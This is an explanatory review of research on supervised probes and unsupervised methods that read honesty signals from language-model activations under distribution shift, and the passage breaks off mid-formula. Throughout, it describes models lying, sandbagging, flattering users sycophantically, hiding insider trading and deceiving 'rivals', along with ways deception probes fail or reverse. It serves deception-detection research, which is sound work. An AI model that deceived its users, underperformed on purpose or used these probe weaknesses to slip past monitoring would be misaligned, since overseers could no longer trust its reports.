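# Supervised Probes and Unsupervised Honesty Signals Under Distribution Shift

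## Honesty signals inside a language model and the problem of untested inputs

An honesty signal is a number that researchers compute from the internal state of a large language model to judge whether a statement is true or whether the model's reply is deceptive. A model computes many thousands of numbers while it processes a sentence, and several research groups have found that some of these differ systematically between true and false statements. A signal built on that difference could flag a false answer that no human can check. However, researchers can only test a signal on inputs whose right answer somebody already knows, and they mostly want to use it where the answer is unknown.

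### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to every token's vector. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) studies LLaMA3-8B, an open model from Meta whose activations have 4,096 entries. It uses the activations at layer 12, where those for true and false statements were furthest apart.

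The choice of token also matters. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave a model a prompt that ended with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada. They then replaced individual activations with those from a copy of the prompt that had "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and measured how far the model's preference moved from the word FALSE towards TRUE. Replacing the activations over the sentence's last word and full stop shifted the preference markedly, which suggests that information about the whole sentence collects there. Most later work on single statements reads the activation at or near that point.

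An activation with 4,096 entries is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction in that space is also a vector with 4,096 entries. The score of an activation a along a direction w is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, written w · a. A linear probe classifies activations by this score alone. The simplest way to obtain w is to subtract the average activation of statements labelled false from the average activation of statements labelled true. Logistic regression, the more common method, adjusts w to make the given labels as probable as possible. In geometric terms, a flat surface separates the true activations from the false ones, and the "truth direction" is perpendicular to it (*Probing the Geometry of Truth*, 2025).

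Marks and Tegmark's best-known set of statements has the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", which anyone with an atlas can label as true or false. Suppose a researcher fits a probe on those statements and then applies it to a sales assistant, a language model that answers customers' questions for an electronics shop. The city statements are the source inputs and the assistant's replies are the target inputs. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift. The replies are a different kind of text from the city statements, so they are out of distribution (OOD) for this probe.

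### Scoring a signal: AUROC

Most of the studies discussed here report a probe's quality as AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A small made-up example illustrates the calculation, with true statements as the positives and rows sorted by score.

| Statement | True? | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Bhopal is in India | yes | 2.1 |
| Tokyo is in Japan | yes | 1.4 |
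| Chicago is in Canada | no | 0.8 |
| Toronto is in Canada | yes | 0.3 |
| Hanoi is in Poland | no | −0.5 |
| Denver is in Vietnam | no | −1.2 |

Pairing each of the three true statements with each of the three false ones gives nine pairs. The true statement scores higher in eight of them; the exception is Toronto, which scores below Chicago. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. If every score changed sign, the true statement would score higher in only one pair, and the AUROC would be about 0.11. An AUROC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, while one near zero means the signal separates the two groups well but in the wrong order.

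AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the statements. Adding 5 to every score in the table would leave the AUROC at 0.89, but a rule that calls a statement true if it scores above zero would now accept all six. A shop that wants an alarm on its sales assistant has to set a threshold, and a shift in the inputs can move all the scores past that threshold while the ranking stays good.

### A true statement and an honest reply

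Papers in this field use truth, honesty, lying and deception to mean several different things. Whether a statement is true depends on the world, while whether a reply is deceptive depends on the speaker. Marks and Tegmark study only the truth of factual statements. They explicitly set aside text such as "Answer this question incorrectly: what country is Paris in? Paris is in Egypt", where the last sentence is false but follows the instruction.

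At the other end, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, study strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. This excludes mistakes and falsehoods stated without intent to mislead. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, choose a target between the two that avoids the question of intent. They train probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false.

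That definition needs an account of what a model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) takes a model's belief to be the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pressures it to lie, provided its answers to related questions agree. The benchmark measures accuracy by comparing this belief with the facts, and honesty by comparing the model's statement with the belief.

The sales assistant example shows that false statements, knowing falsehoods and misleading replies can occur separately. A customer asks whether the warranty covers water damage, and a product sheet in the assistant's prompt states that it does not. If the assistant answers that it does, the reply is a knowing falsehood. If the sheet is out of date and wrongly promises cover, an assistant that repeats it makes a false statement without deceiving anyone. If the sheet wrongly denies cover and the assistant promises it anyway,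 the promise is true but still counts as a knowing falsehood under Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition, which expressly allows this case. An assistant that praises the length of the warranty and leaves out the water damage may mislead the customer even though every sentence is true.

A probe fitted on city statements has at best learned to track truth as the model represents it. It could catch the knowing falsehood about the warranty, but it would probably not flag the honest mistake, and it has nothing to detect in the misleading omission. One way to handle the omission is to ask the assistant a direct question afterwards, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and read the signal on its yes or no. Hollinsworth and colleagues build much of their training data this way, since a deceptive reply followed by "Yes" contains a plain falsehood even if the reply itself did not.

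Mixing up the two targets can reverse a signal. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) put true and false statements after a request to pretend to be a dishonest person, and labelled the true statements as lies because the user expects false ones. A probe fitted on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements.

### Where labels are available, and where they are not

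Researchers have plenty of labels for simple facts and for staged lies. In a typical staged pair, described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the same unfinished sentence about the blue whale follows an instruction to pretend to be an honest person in one prompt and a deceptive person in the other. Labeling each example by its instruction is easy, but the model may not have followed the instruction. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that in 29 to 41% of one such dataset, depending on model size, the model failed to lie when instructed to. Some researchers therefore use a stricter rule. In the data behind *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie only if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right.

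Even under the stricter rule, it can be unclear whether a model is lying. Smith and colleagues describe a test prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, responded by narrating how it snapped to attention and spoke in a steady voice. It was apparently writing fiction, and they doubt that there was any deceptive intent for a detector to find. They also report that telling Gemini it is Qwen, another company's model, seems to change what it believes about its own identity, in which case "I am Qwen" is not a lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) compare every statement with what the model consistently says as an ordinary helpful assistant, so a flat-earther persona's claims count as lies. They chose this standard because the user receives the same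 wrong information either way.

People would most like to detect strategic deception, in which a model deceives for reasons of its own, and wrong answers to questions that no human can settle. Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks examples of strategic deception that anyone can label with confidence, so nobody can currently check whether detectors built on simple settings work on the real thing. They do not claim that these detectors will fail. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start from a similar difficulty in judging which answers are true, since human supervision may become less effective as models take on more complex subjects.

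Researchers can narrow the gap by training the secret into the model. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built 13 models with hidden beliefs and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues compare two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, where the denial is true of one and false of the other. The text doesn't reveal which denial is false, so the label has to come from knowledge of how each model was trained. Smith and colleagues are less optimistic about this approach than they were, because researchers still have to show that the training produced a belief and not merely a habit of speech. Still, the approach extends testing to lies that a reader of the transcript could not identify.

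### Kinds of shift

Since the labelled inputs and the wanted inputs differ, everything depends on how they differ. Five kinds of shift recur in the literature:

- Topic: the source statements concern cities and the target statements concern Spanish vocabulary, or warranties.
- Negation: "The city of Bhopal is in India" becomes "The city of Bhopal is not in India", which turns a true statement into a false one with almost the same words.
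- Format: the content stays the same and the wording or layout changes, which in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) was enough to take AUROC from at least 0.9997 to between 0.52 and 0.59.
- Type of lie: a probe fitted on fabrications meets omissions, or one fitted on instructed lies meets spontaneous ones, two contrasts that *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) examines.
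- Difficulty: a probe fitted on easy questions meets hard ones, as when Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, fit a probe on number comparisons and apply it to solutions of mathematics problems.

The step from city statements to a sales assistant combines several of these. The topic changes, a bare sentence becomes a reply in a conversation, and there is now an incentive to mislead. If the probe failed, it would be unclear which change was responsible, so controlled studies tend to vary one thing at a time. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) tested a similar step by training a lie detector on lies about factual questions and applying it to lies in a sales scenario, although that detector used the model's answers to unrelated follow-up questions rather than its activations.

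### Where labels enter each method

A supervised probe is fitted with labels, but only on source inputs. The labels determine both the direction and its sign, meaning which end stands for "true". The probe is not fitted on the sales assistant's replies, so it is useful there only if the direction that separates true from false statements about cities also separates true from false replies about warranties. An easy-to-hard probe applies the same method to a shift in difficulty, using labels for the easy set and none for the hard one.

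Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced, needs no labels, unlike a supervised probe, so a researcher can fit it directly on the target questions. To build a contrast pair, the researcher writes out a question such as "Does the warranty cover water damage?" once with "Yes" appended and once with "No", then records the activation at the last token of each version. Subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No", removes the difference due to the appended word. CCS then finds a direction that gives the two activations in each pair confident and opposite scores. A related method applies principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, to the differences between the paired activations.

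Truth fits the requirement because exactly one answer in each pair is true, but other properties may fit it too. In most of the shop's pairs, one answer might help close a sale while the other does not, and a direction that tracks this property would also give confident and opposite scores. Without labels, CCS cannot identify which of the two properties the researcher wanted.

The label-free methods also use labels in smaller choices. CCS does not determine the sign of its direction. Burns and colleagues score both signs on the test set and keep the better accuracy, so their reported accuracy cannot fall below 50%. They also sketch a way to choose the sign without labels. Canavan and colleagues pick the sign that gives the higher AUROC, and they read activations at the layer where CCS performs best on the unmodified version of their mathematics problems. A supervised probe's sign is not chosen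 using labels from the target inputs, so its ranking of those inputs can be reversed. Comparisons between the two kinds of method have to account for this difference.

Labels enter even later with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. Developers train it on general text without labels for truth or deception, and someone must then choose which of its units, called SAE features, to use as the signal. One option is to search the short descriptions that another language model has written for the features and pick a feature whose description mentions deception. Another is to keep the few features that best separate labelled examples, which gives a sparse SAE probe. These labels again come from source inputs, so the choice of features faces the same shift as an ordinary supervised probe.

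These methods all also need labels for their final test. Canavan and colleagues score theirs against the known answers to a held-out set of problems, and they point out that those answers would not exist for real tasks beyond human ability.

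## Supervised honesty probes: how they are trained and how far they transfer

To build a supervised probe, researchers collect labelled examples, choose a layer, choose which tokens to read, and fit a direction to the activations at those tokens. Of these choices, the labelled examples seem to most affect how the probe performs on other data.

### Two kinds of training data

Some probes are trained on true and false statements. Ying and colleagues, for example, have a user ask for a fact, insert a claim as the model's reply, and label the claim true or false. A true claim and its false counterpart must differ in wording, so the probe may learn those differences as well as the difference in truth.

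Other probes learn from instructed pairs, like the blue whale example in the previous section, that differ only in whether the model is told to be honest or deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, and Bajwa and Poesio (2026) rebuilt it on a smaller model in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They used 306 true facts and cut each one off five words early, as in "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", so the model could complete it truthfully or falsely. The probe reads only the model's completion, because the instruction in the system prompt would reveal the label.

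Any difference between the paired activations must therefore come from the system prompt. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues expected this difference to represent an intention to complete the fact deceptively. However, the model never lies in this data, because it did not write the replies and every word in them is true. The direction might instead represent the deceptive character that the prompt describes.

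With either kind of data, a probe can score perfectly without detecting dishonesty. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe on honest and false answers about 12 geography facts and reported an AUROC of 1.0 on science and history. But every lie followed the same fiction-game prompt and every honest answer followed a short direct question, so the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt, as Nyoma concedes.

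### Choosing the layer and the tokens

Researchers usually choose the layer by cross-validation, which means fitting the probe on part of the labelled data and scoring it on the rest, in rotation. Bajwa and Poesio did this for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and picked layer 12, but the probes for layers 11 to 20 all had an AUROC of at least 0.996. Researchers can't tell from scores this close which layer will transfer best.

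The choice of layer can matter a great deal. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on instructed pairs in Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on replies about whether the model knew the answer to a hazardous question. The lies were mostly denials of knowledge that the model had shown elsewhere. The layer 20 probe usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies, with an AUROC of 0.109, whereas the layer 40 probe reached 0.936. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found a much smaller effect on average, with layer choice explaining 2.7% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes. However, that analysis compared only three layers of Gemma 2 9B, and an average over datasets can hide a reversal on one of them.

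A reply also has many tokens, and a researcher can read only the last one, average over all of them, or learn a weight for each. For a linear probe, averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation. The best option depends on where in the reply the relevant difference lies. On Bajwa and Poesio's two held-out deception sets combined, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.722 when it averaged over tokens and 0.571 when it read only the last. Last-token probes did best on sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), because those replies followed a template and differed mainly in the final word.

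### Fitting the direction

Logistic regression converts an activation a into a probability:

p = σ(w · a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

With y equal to 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones, the fitting procedure chooses w and b to minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖².

The sum is large when the probe assigns low probabilities to the correct labels. The last term penalises a long w, which limits how closely the probe can fit the quirks of a small training set. Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of the label change linearly with the activation. For the probe to transfer, whatever separated the classes in the source data must also separate them in the target data.

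The difference-of-means method needs no optimisation. It sets

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of the positive and negative examples. This direction isolates truth only if other properties are balanced across the two classes and cancel in the subtraction. If the true statements were longer on average, w would partly measure length. Instructed pairs are well suited to this method because both halves of each pair contain the same sentence.

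Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which the methods disagree even though the data has no confounds. An invented example with two-entry activations shows why. Truth adds 1 to the first entry and falsehood subtracts 1. Independently of truth, formal wording adds 2 to both entries and casual wording subtracts 2 from both.

| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
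| True, formal | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| True, casual | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| False, formal | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| False, casual | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 |

The difference of means points along (1, 0), the direction in which truth changes the activation. Its AUROC is only 0.75 because formality also shifts the first entry. Logistic regression with little or no penalty gives (1, −1), which cancels formality and separates the classes perfectly. But its score also depends on the second entry, which truth does not affect. New variation in that entry in the target inputs would change the logistic probe's scores but not those of the difference of means.

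A compromise is w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ tilts the direction away from properties that vary independently of the label, much as logistic regression does. Marks and Tegmark recommend this version when the new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, and the plain difference μ⁺ − μ⁻ otherwise.

### From instructed pairs to strategic deception

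Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fitted a logistic regression on instructed pairs at layer 22 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. They tested it on situations where the model had a reason to deceive, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). These situations were very different from the training data, which used unfinished sentences about subjects such as planets and whales. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that the probe's AUROCs on such datasets were above 0.96. However, the probe also flagged some completely honest replies, and a version rebuilt on Gemma 2 9B flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

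The result only partly replicates on a smaller model. Bajwa and Poesio copied the training design on Llama-3.1-8B and tried five combinations of fitting method and token choice. Four of the five scored above 0.95 on the AI Liar dataset, where the best reached 0.992, but the best score on the Roleplaying dataset was 0.706.

They suggest that the gap reflects how each test set defines deception. In AI Liar, deception is context-defined. Both halves of a pair have the same user question and assistant answer, and only the background information in the system prompt makes one answer deceptive. For example, "This laptop runs for ten hours" would be honest if the shop's product sheet listed ten hours and deceptive if it listed four. In Roleplaying, deception is content-defined, so the scenario and question stay fixed while the assistant answers honestly in one half and falsely in the other.

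The training pairs are context-defined, so AI Liar is the smaller shift. A high score on AI Liar might even mean that the probe responds to an incriminating prompt regardless of what the assistant then says. AI Liar also has only 54 examples, compared with 742 in Roleplaying. But the type of definition cannot be the whole explanation, because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored 0.964 on Roleplaying with the 70B model. Bajwa and Poesio consider model size the most plausible reason for the difference, although they did not run their own pipeline on a larger model.

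### From one dataset to many

Poor transfer was already a concern for probes trained on ordinary questions and answers. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes for LLaMA2-7b-chat on TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat common human falsehoods. The logistic probe classified 82% of held-out TruthfulQA examples correctly but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. The difference-of-means probe fell from 77% to 51%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct was more accurate than either probe on those eight datasets, averaging 63%.

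Liu and colleagues then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested on the same eight datasets, which belong to three kinds of task absent from training. Accuracy rose to about 69% for logistic regression and 70% for the difference of means. The variety of datasets mattered far more than the number of examples, since ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. They took these results as evidence for a universal truthfulness hyperplane, a single flat surface that separates correct from incorrect outputs across tasks.

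The evidence is encouraging but modest. Asking the model directly gave about 65% in this second comparison, and reading activations improved on that by roughly five points. No fitting method was consistently better. The difference of means was slightly ahead when the kind of task was new, and clearly ahead on Mistral-7b (77% against 72%), while logistic regression was better when the training data included the test dataset's own training examples.

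### The Truthfulness Spectrum study

Ying and colleagues tested transfer more systematically on Llama-3.3-70B. They built sets of statements for five types of truth:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as inferences from "if" statements
- fictional, such as who carried the One Ring
- ethical, based on judgements of everyday actions

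They added two sets of lies to these. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions with no extra context, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. A reply counts as a lie if the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. The honest examples use the same questions and biographies, but the user prefers the model's original answer. The other set is expectation-inverted lying, described in the previous section, in which the user asks for a dishonest person's statements, so a true statement counts as the lie. They also included existing tests of insider trading, sandbagging and role-playing.

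For each set, the researchers trained a logistic probe on average activations at layer 33 and tested it on every other set. This produces a transfer matrix, with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. Selected results are below.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Each set | The same set, held-out examples | above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
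| Other kinds of truth and lying | Sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five truth types | about 0.28 |

All five truth types transferred well to one another and transferred to some of the existing deception tests. The 0.28 is the reversal described in the previous section. More surprisingly, in the opposite direction, truth probes have near-chance AUROC on the expectation-inverted examples. If they tracked literal truth under any prompt, they would rank those examples almost perfectly backwards. The near-chance result suggests that asking for a dishonest person's statements changes how the model represents those statements.

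A single probe trained on all the sets together did about as well on each set as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that all these domains share a direction, even though training on a single domain does not find it. The test examples were new, but they came from the same domains as the training data. The experiment therefore shows that one direction can cover every kind of lie in the training data, but it did not test other kinds. They warn that new types of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

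They also found a close geometric match for the pattern of transfer. An ordinary cosine, which measures the angle between two probe directions, was near zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. They replaced it with

(w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)],

where w_A is the direction of the transferred probe, w_B is the direction of a probe trained on the target domain, and Σ is the covariance of the target activations. This "Mahalanobis cosine similarity" accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. The formula is equivalent to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target inputs. Seen that way, the close match is less mysterious: if one probe ranks the target inputs almost perfectly, any probe whose scores agree with it will rank them well too. The measure cannot forecast performance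 on unlabelled inputs, because w_B requires target labels.

The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant seems to make sycophantic lies harder to catch. Probes trained on four of the truth types reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, which had not had this training, but only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. In two pairs of Qwen models, the drop in alignment appeared only with a stronger penalty on the length of w. A probe validated on a base model may therefore need retesting after assistant training, although even the base-model scores are too low for reliable detection.

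### Probes matched to a type of lie

If lies differ this much, a developer might do better with a separate probe for each kind. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tested this by varying the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions. The wording explained 70.6% of the variation among its 2,000 probes, while the choice of training facts explained 2.5%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the wording explained 71.0%.

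The researchers wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, including evasion, bluffing and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The probe trained on the original honest-or-deceptive pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, selected on separate validation examples, reached 0.721. Picking the best type-specific probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but this selection used the test results, so part of the gain is due to chance.

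Repeatedly splitting each dataset in half tests whether a probe's advantage holds on data that wasn't used to select it. The type-specific probe that did best on one half also did best on the other 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. However, the types don't correspond neatly to separate directions. On artificial datasets built for each type, the matching probe was among the top three in only 8 of 16 cases, and many probes gave strongly correlated scores.

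The largest improvement came on questions of known fact from the MASK benchmark, where AUROC rose from 0.374 with the original probe to 0.697 with a probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure. One example casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson and asks whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The original probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions about overt lies did not. The researchers suspect that the original probe flags true statements as deceptive when the assigned role calls for a lie. They recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them and choose a probe to match, though this helps only if the deception that occurs is the kind they expected.

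### Persona and knowledge directions

Al Zami and colleagues tried to avoid fitting a probe to any particular set of lies. They asked a model to play deceptive and honest characters, averaged its activations for each character, and subtracted the honest average from the deceptive one. They call this difference of means a persona direction. Because the classes are characters, individual replies don't need to be labeled as lies.

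One study compared persona directions with logistic probes on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies written by four open models. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on a single dataset averaged 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the others, while a persona direction built from an enlarged set of characters averaged 0.916. The persona method also beat single-dataset probes on Mistral and Gemma models but failed on Qwen, where it averaged 0.453 against the probes' 0.559. A new prompt kept Qwen in character much more often but raised the average only to 0.469, so poor role-play does not fully explain the failure.

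Part of the success on Llama came from the wording of the replies. In the dataset about hazardous questions, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, and a simple rule that flags any denial has an AUROC of 0.916 without reading activations. To control for wording, the researchers tested the persona direction on 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." It scored 0.721. They also scored 1,000 random directions on the same replies, and the top 2.5% reached 0.733 or more. The persona direction therefore had no clear advantage over random directions when the wording was held constant.

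Their knowledge direction targets this case. They wrote 60 questions whose answers the model knows and 60 whose answers nobody could know, then inserted the same denials after both. The difference between the two sets' average activations should indicate whether the model knows the answer it claims not to know. On the identical replies from Llama, this direction scored 0.793, above the random range. It also succeeded on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where only 34 lies were available. The lies and honest denials answered different questions, so differences in subject matter may contribute to these results. An ordinary supervised probe at the same layer performed about as well on Llama, scoring 0.779.

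### One general direction or several

These results support two readings. Models may have a general direction for truth or deception, which a probe trained on narrow data approximates poorly. Or models may represent different kinds of falsehood along different directions, so that a probe learns the directions for whichever kinds its training data contain.

The gains from varied training data favour the first reading. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports that probes with near-perfect scores collapsed when the style of the text changed, while probes trained on several styles averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on unseen styles. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) also supports this reading. It split Llama-3.1-8B's activations into principal components and trained a probe on the Roleplaying dataset. Keeping only components chosen by interpreting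 what they represent raised AUROC on an insider-trading test from 0.706 to 0.881, so activations from the original training data contained a better direction than the standard fit found. The gain on sandbagging was much smaller, from 0.606 to 0.662, and the experiment covered only one model and one training set.

Other results suggest that models encode deception along several directions. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, one-dimensional probes reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five or more dimensions consistently recovered the signal. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. They found about 20 directions that encode deception in a 3B Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, since many of the directions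 may carry the same information.

Ying and colleagues used a similar procedure to look for both kinds of direction in the same model. They trained a probe on all domains, took its direction v (scaled to length 1), and replaced each activation a with a − (v · a)v to remove its component along v. The first direction removed classified between 85% and 100% of examples correctly, depending on the domain. After several rounds, they trained new probes on one domain at a time. Most of these performed well on their own domain and near chance on the others. The two readings are therefore compatible, and the researchers propose a spectrum from general to specific directions, with some shared by only a few domains.

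They also tested whether the model uses these directions when it answers factual questions. On Llama-8B, adding most of the domain-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, while adding the general direction slightly reduced it. One explanation they offer is that the general direction is only a mixture of specific ones. A mixture could still work for monitoring, but there would be less reason to expect it to detect kinds of lies that were not in the mix.

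A more direct test is to train a probe on several kinds of lie and evaluate it on one left out. Al Zami and colleagues ran a version of this on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on all the other datasets together averaged 0.850, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single dataset. Without the dataset about hazardous questions, the pooled average rose to 0.915. Broader training helped probes detect lies outside the training set, but denials of knowledge remained an exception.

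## Why a supervised probe can learn the wrong direction

A supervised probe only has to separate its training examples, and many directions usually do that. Some track truth or deception, while others track something that happened to correlate with it in the training data. Researchers have traced failures on new data to three causes: labels that coincide in training, cues specific to the source dataset, and training text in a single style.

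### Labels that coincide in training

Negated statements provided an early example. Bürger and colleagues modelled the activation of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

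If every training statement is affirmative, p is always 1 and the last two terms merge into τ(t_G + t_P). No amount of such data can separate the two directions. A difference-of-means probe would learn a multiple of t_G + t_P. On negated statements, the gap between its average scores for true and false statements would then be proportional to

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖².

The probe transfers if t_G is clearly longer than t_P, reverses if t_P is clearly longer, and fails if their lengths are similar. On LLaMA3-8B, t_P by itself had an AUROC close to one on affirmative statements and close to zero on negated ones, while t_G was close to one on both. Adding negated statements to the training set makes p vary, so the fit can estimate t_G and t_P separately.

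Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which two labels coincide exactly. The system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a single letter, and the prompt assigns new letters to 0 and 1 on every trial, so no letter consistently stands for either value.

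| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

A truth probe uses the secret bit as its label, but on ally trials the secret bit always equals the prescribed answer. A researcher who fits a probe only on ally trials therefore cannot tell which of the two it has learned. On rival trials, a probe that learned the secret bit would produce the opposite ranking from one that learned the prescribed answer.

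Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals, until it answered every rival falsely. A logistic probe fitted on ally trials, reading the final layer just before the answer, had an AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together, again with the secret bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same rival trials in all three runs, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

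### Why the two AUROCs sum to one

The probe scores 0.006 for the secret bit and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The two labels are identical on ally trials, so fitting a probe to either one on the same activations produces the same probe.

Draw one rival trial whose bit is 1 and another whose bit is 0, and call their probe scores s₁ and s₀. Counting ties as one half, the AUROC for truth is

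P(s₁ > s₀) + ½P(s₁ = s₀).

For the prescribed answer, the positive examples are the rival trials whose bit is 0, because the game prescribes the answer 1 there. The AUROC is therefore

P(s₀ > s₁) + ½P(s₁ = s₀).

Adding the two gives P(s₁ > s₀) + P(s₀ > s₁) + P(s₁ = s₀), which is 1 because exactly one of these outcomes must occur. Jayabahu checked the equality in 751 combinations of model configuration and layer and found only rounding error. The check confirms that the code works, since the equality follows from the labels alone.

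The identity does not determine which property a particular probe will track. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, trained on the same game, learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the secret bit. Their ally-fitted probes did not reverse, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the secret bit. Whether a probe reversed also depended on the layer. In one Gemma run, the ally-fitted probe worked in the middle of the network, but its AUROC fell to 0.354 at layer 26 of 42 and to 0.008 at layer 27.

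Reversing the sign of the ally-fitted probe would fix its ranking of rival trials but worsen its ranking of ally trials. Truth equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, so no weighted sum of the user's role and the prescribed answer can reproduce it. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial learned a different direction, whose cosine with the ally-fitted direction was only 0.53 to 0.59 at the final layer in four of the reward-trained models.

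Jayabahu acknowledges that the mixed probe had 700 training examples while the ally-fitted probe had about 350, and that there was no comparison with equal numbers. More ally trials could not have separated the two labels, but they might have changed which direction the probe learned. The experiment shows that the secret bit was linearly readable, but not how much of the gain came from separating the labels.

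The other limit is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the mixed probe may be reading a retained copy of it. Its results would then be weak evidence about facts that a model has to work out. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the bit depends on a comparison, such as whether one queue holds fewer items than another. On a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, so it was probably not copying a word from the prompt. However, no model in this version deceived rivals reliably, and three attempts to train one by reinforcement learning failed. For inferred facts, the case where a model is fully deceptive and a probe scores near zero therefore remains untested.

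### Coinciding labels in ordinary training data

Instructed pairs can have the same problem, because the label "the prompt asked for a lie" often agrees with the label "the model lied". Suppose each question appears once with an honest instruction and once with a deceptive one, and let d_honest and d_deceptive be the fractions of answers that are lies under each. With the honest instruction the labels agree when the model does not lie, and with the deceptive one they agree when it does. The overall rate of agreement is

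γ = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive].

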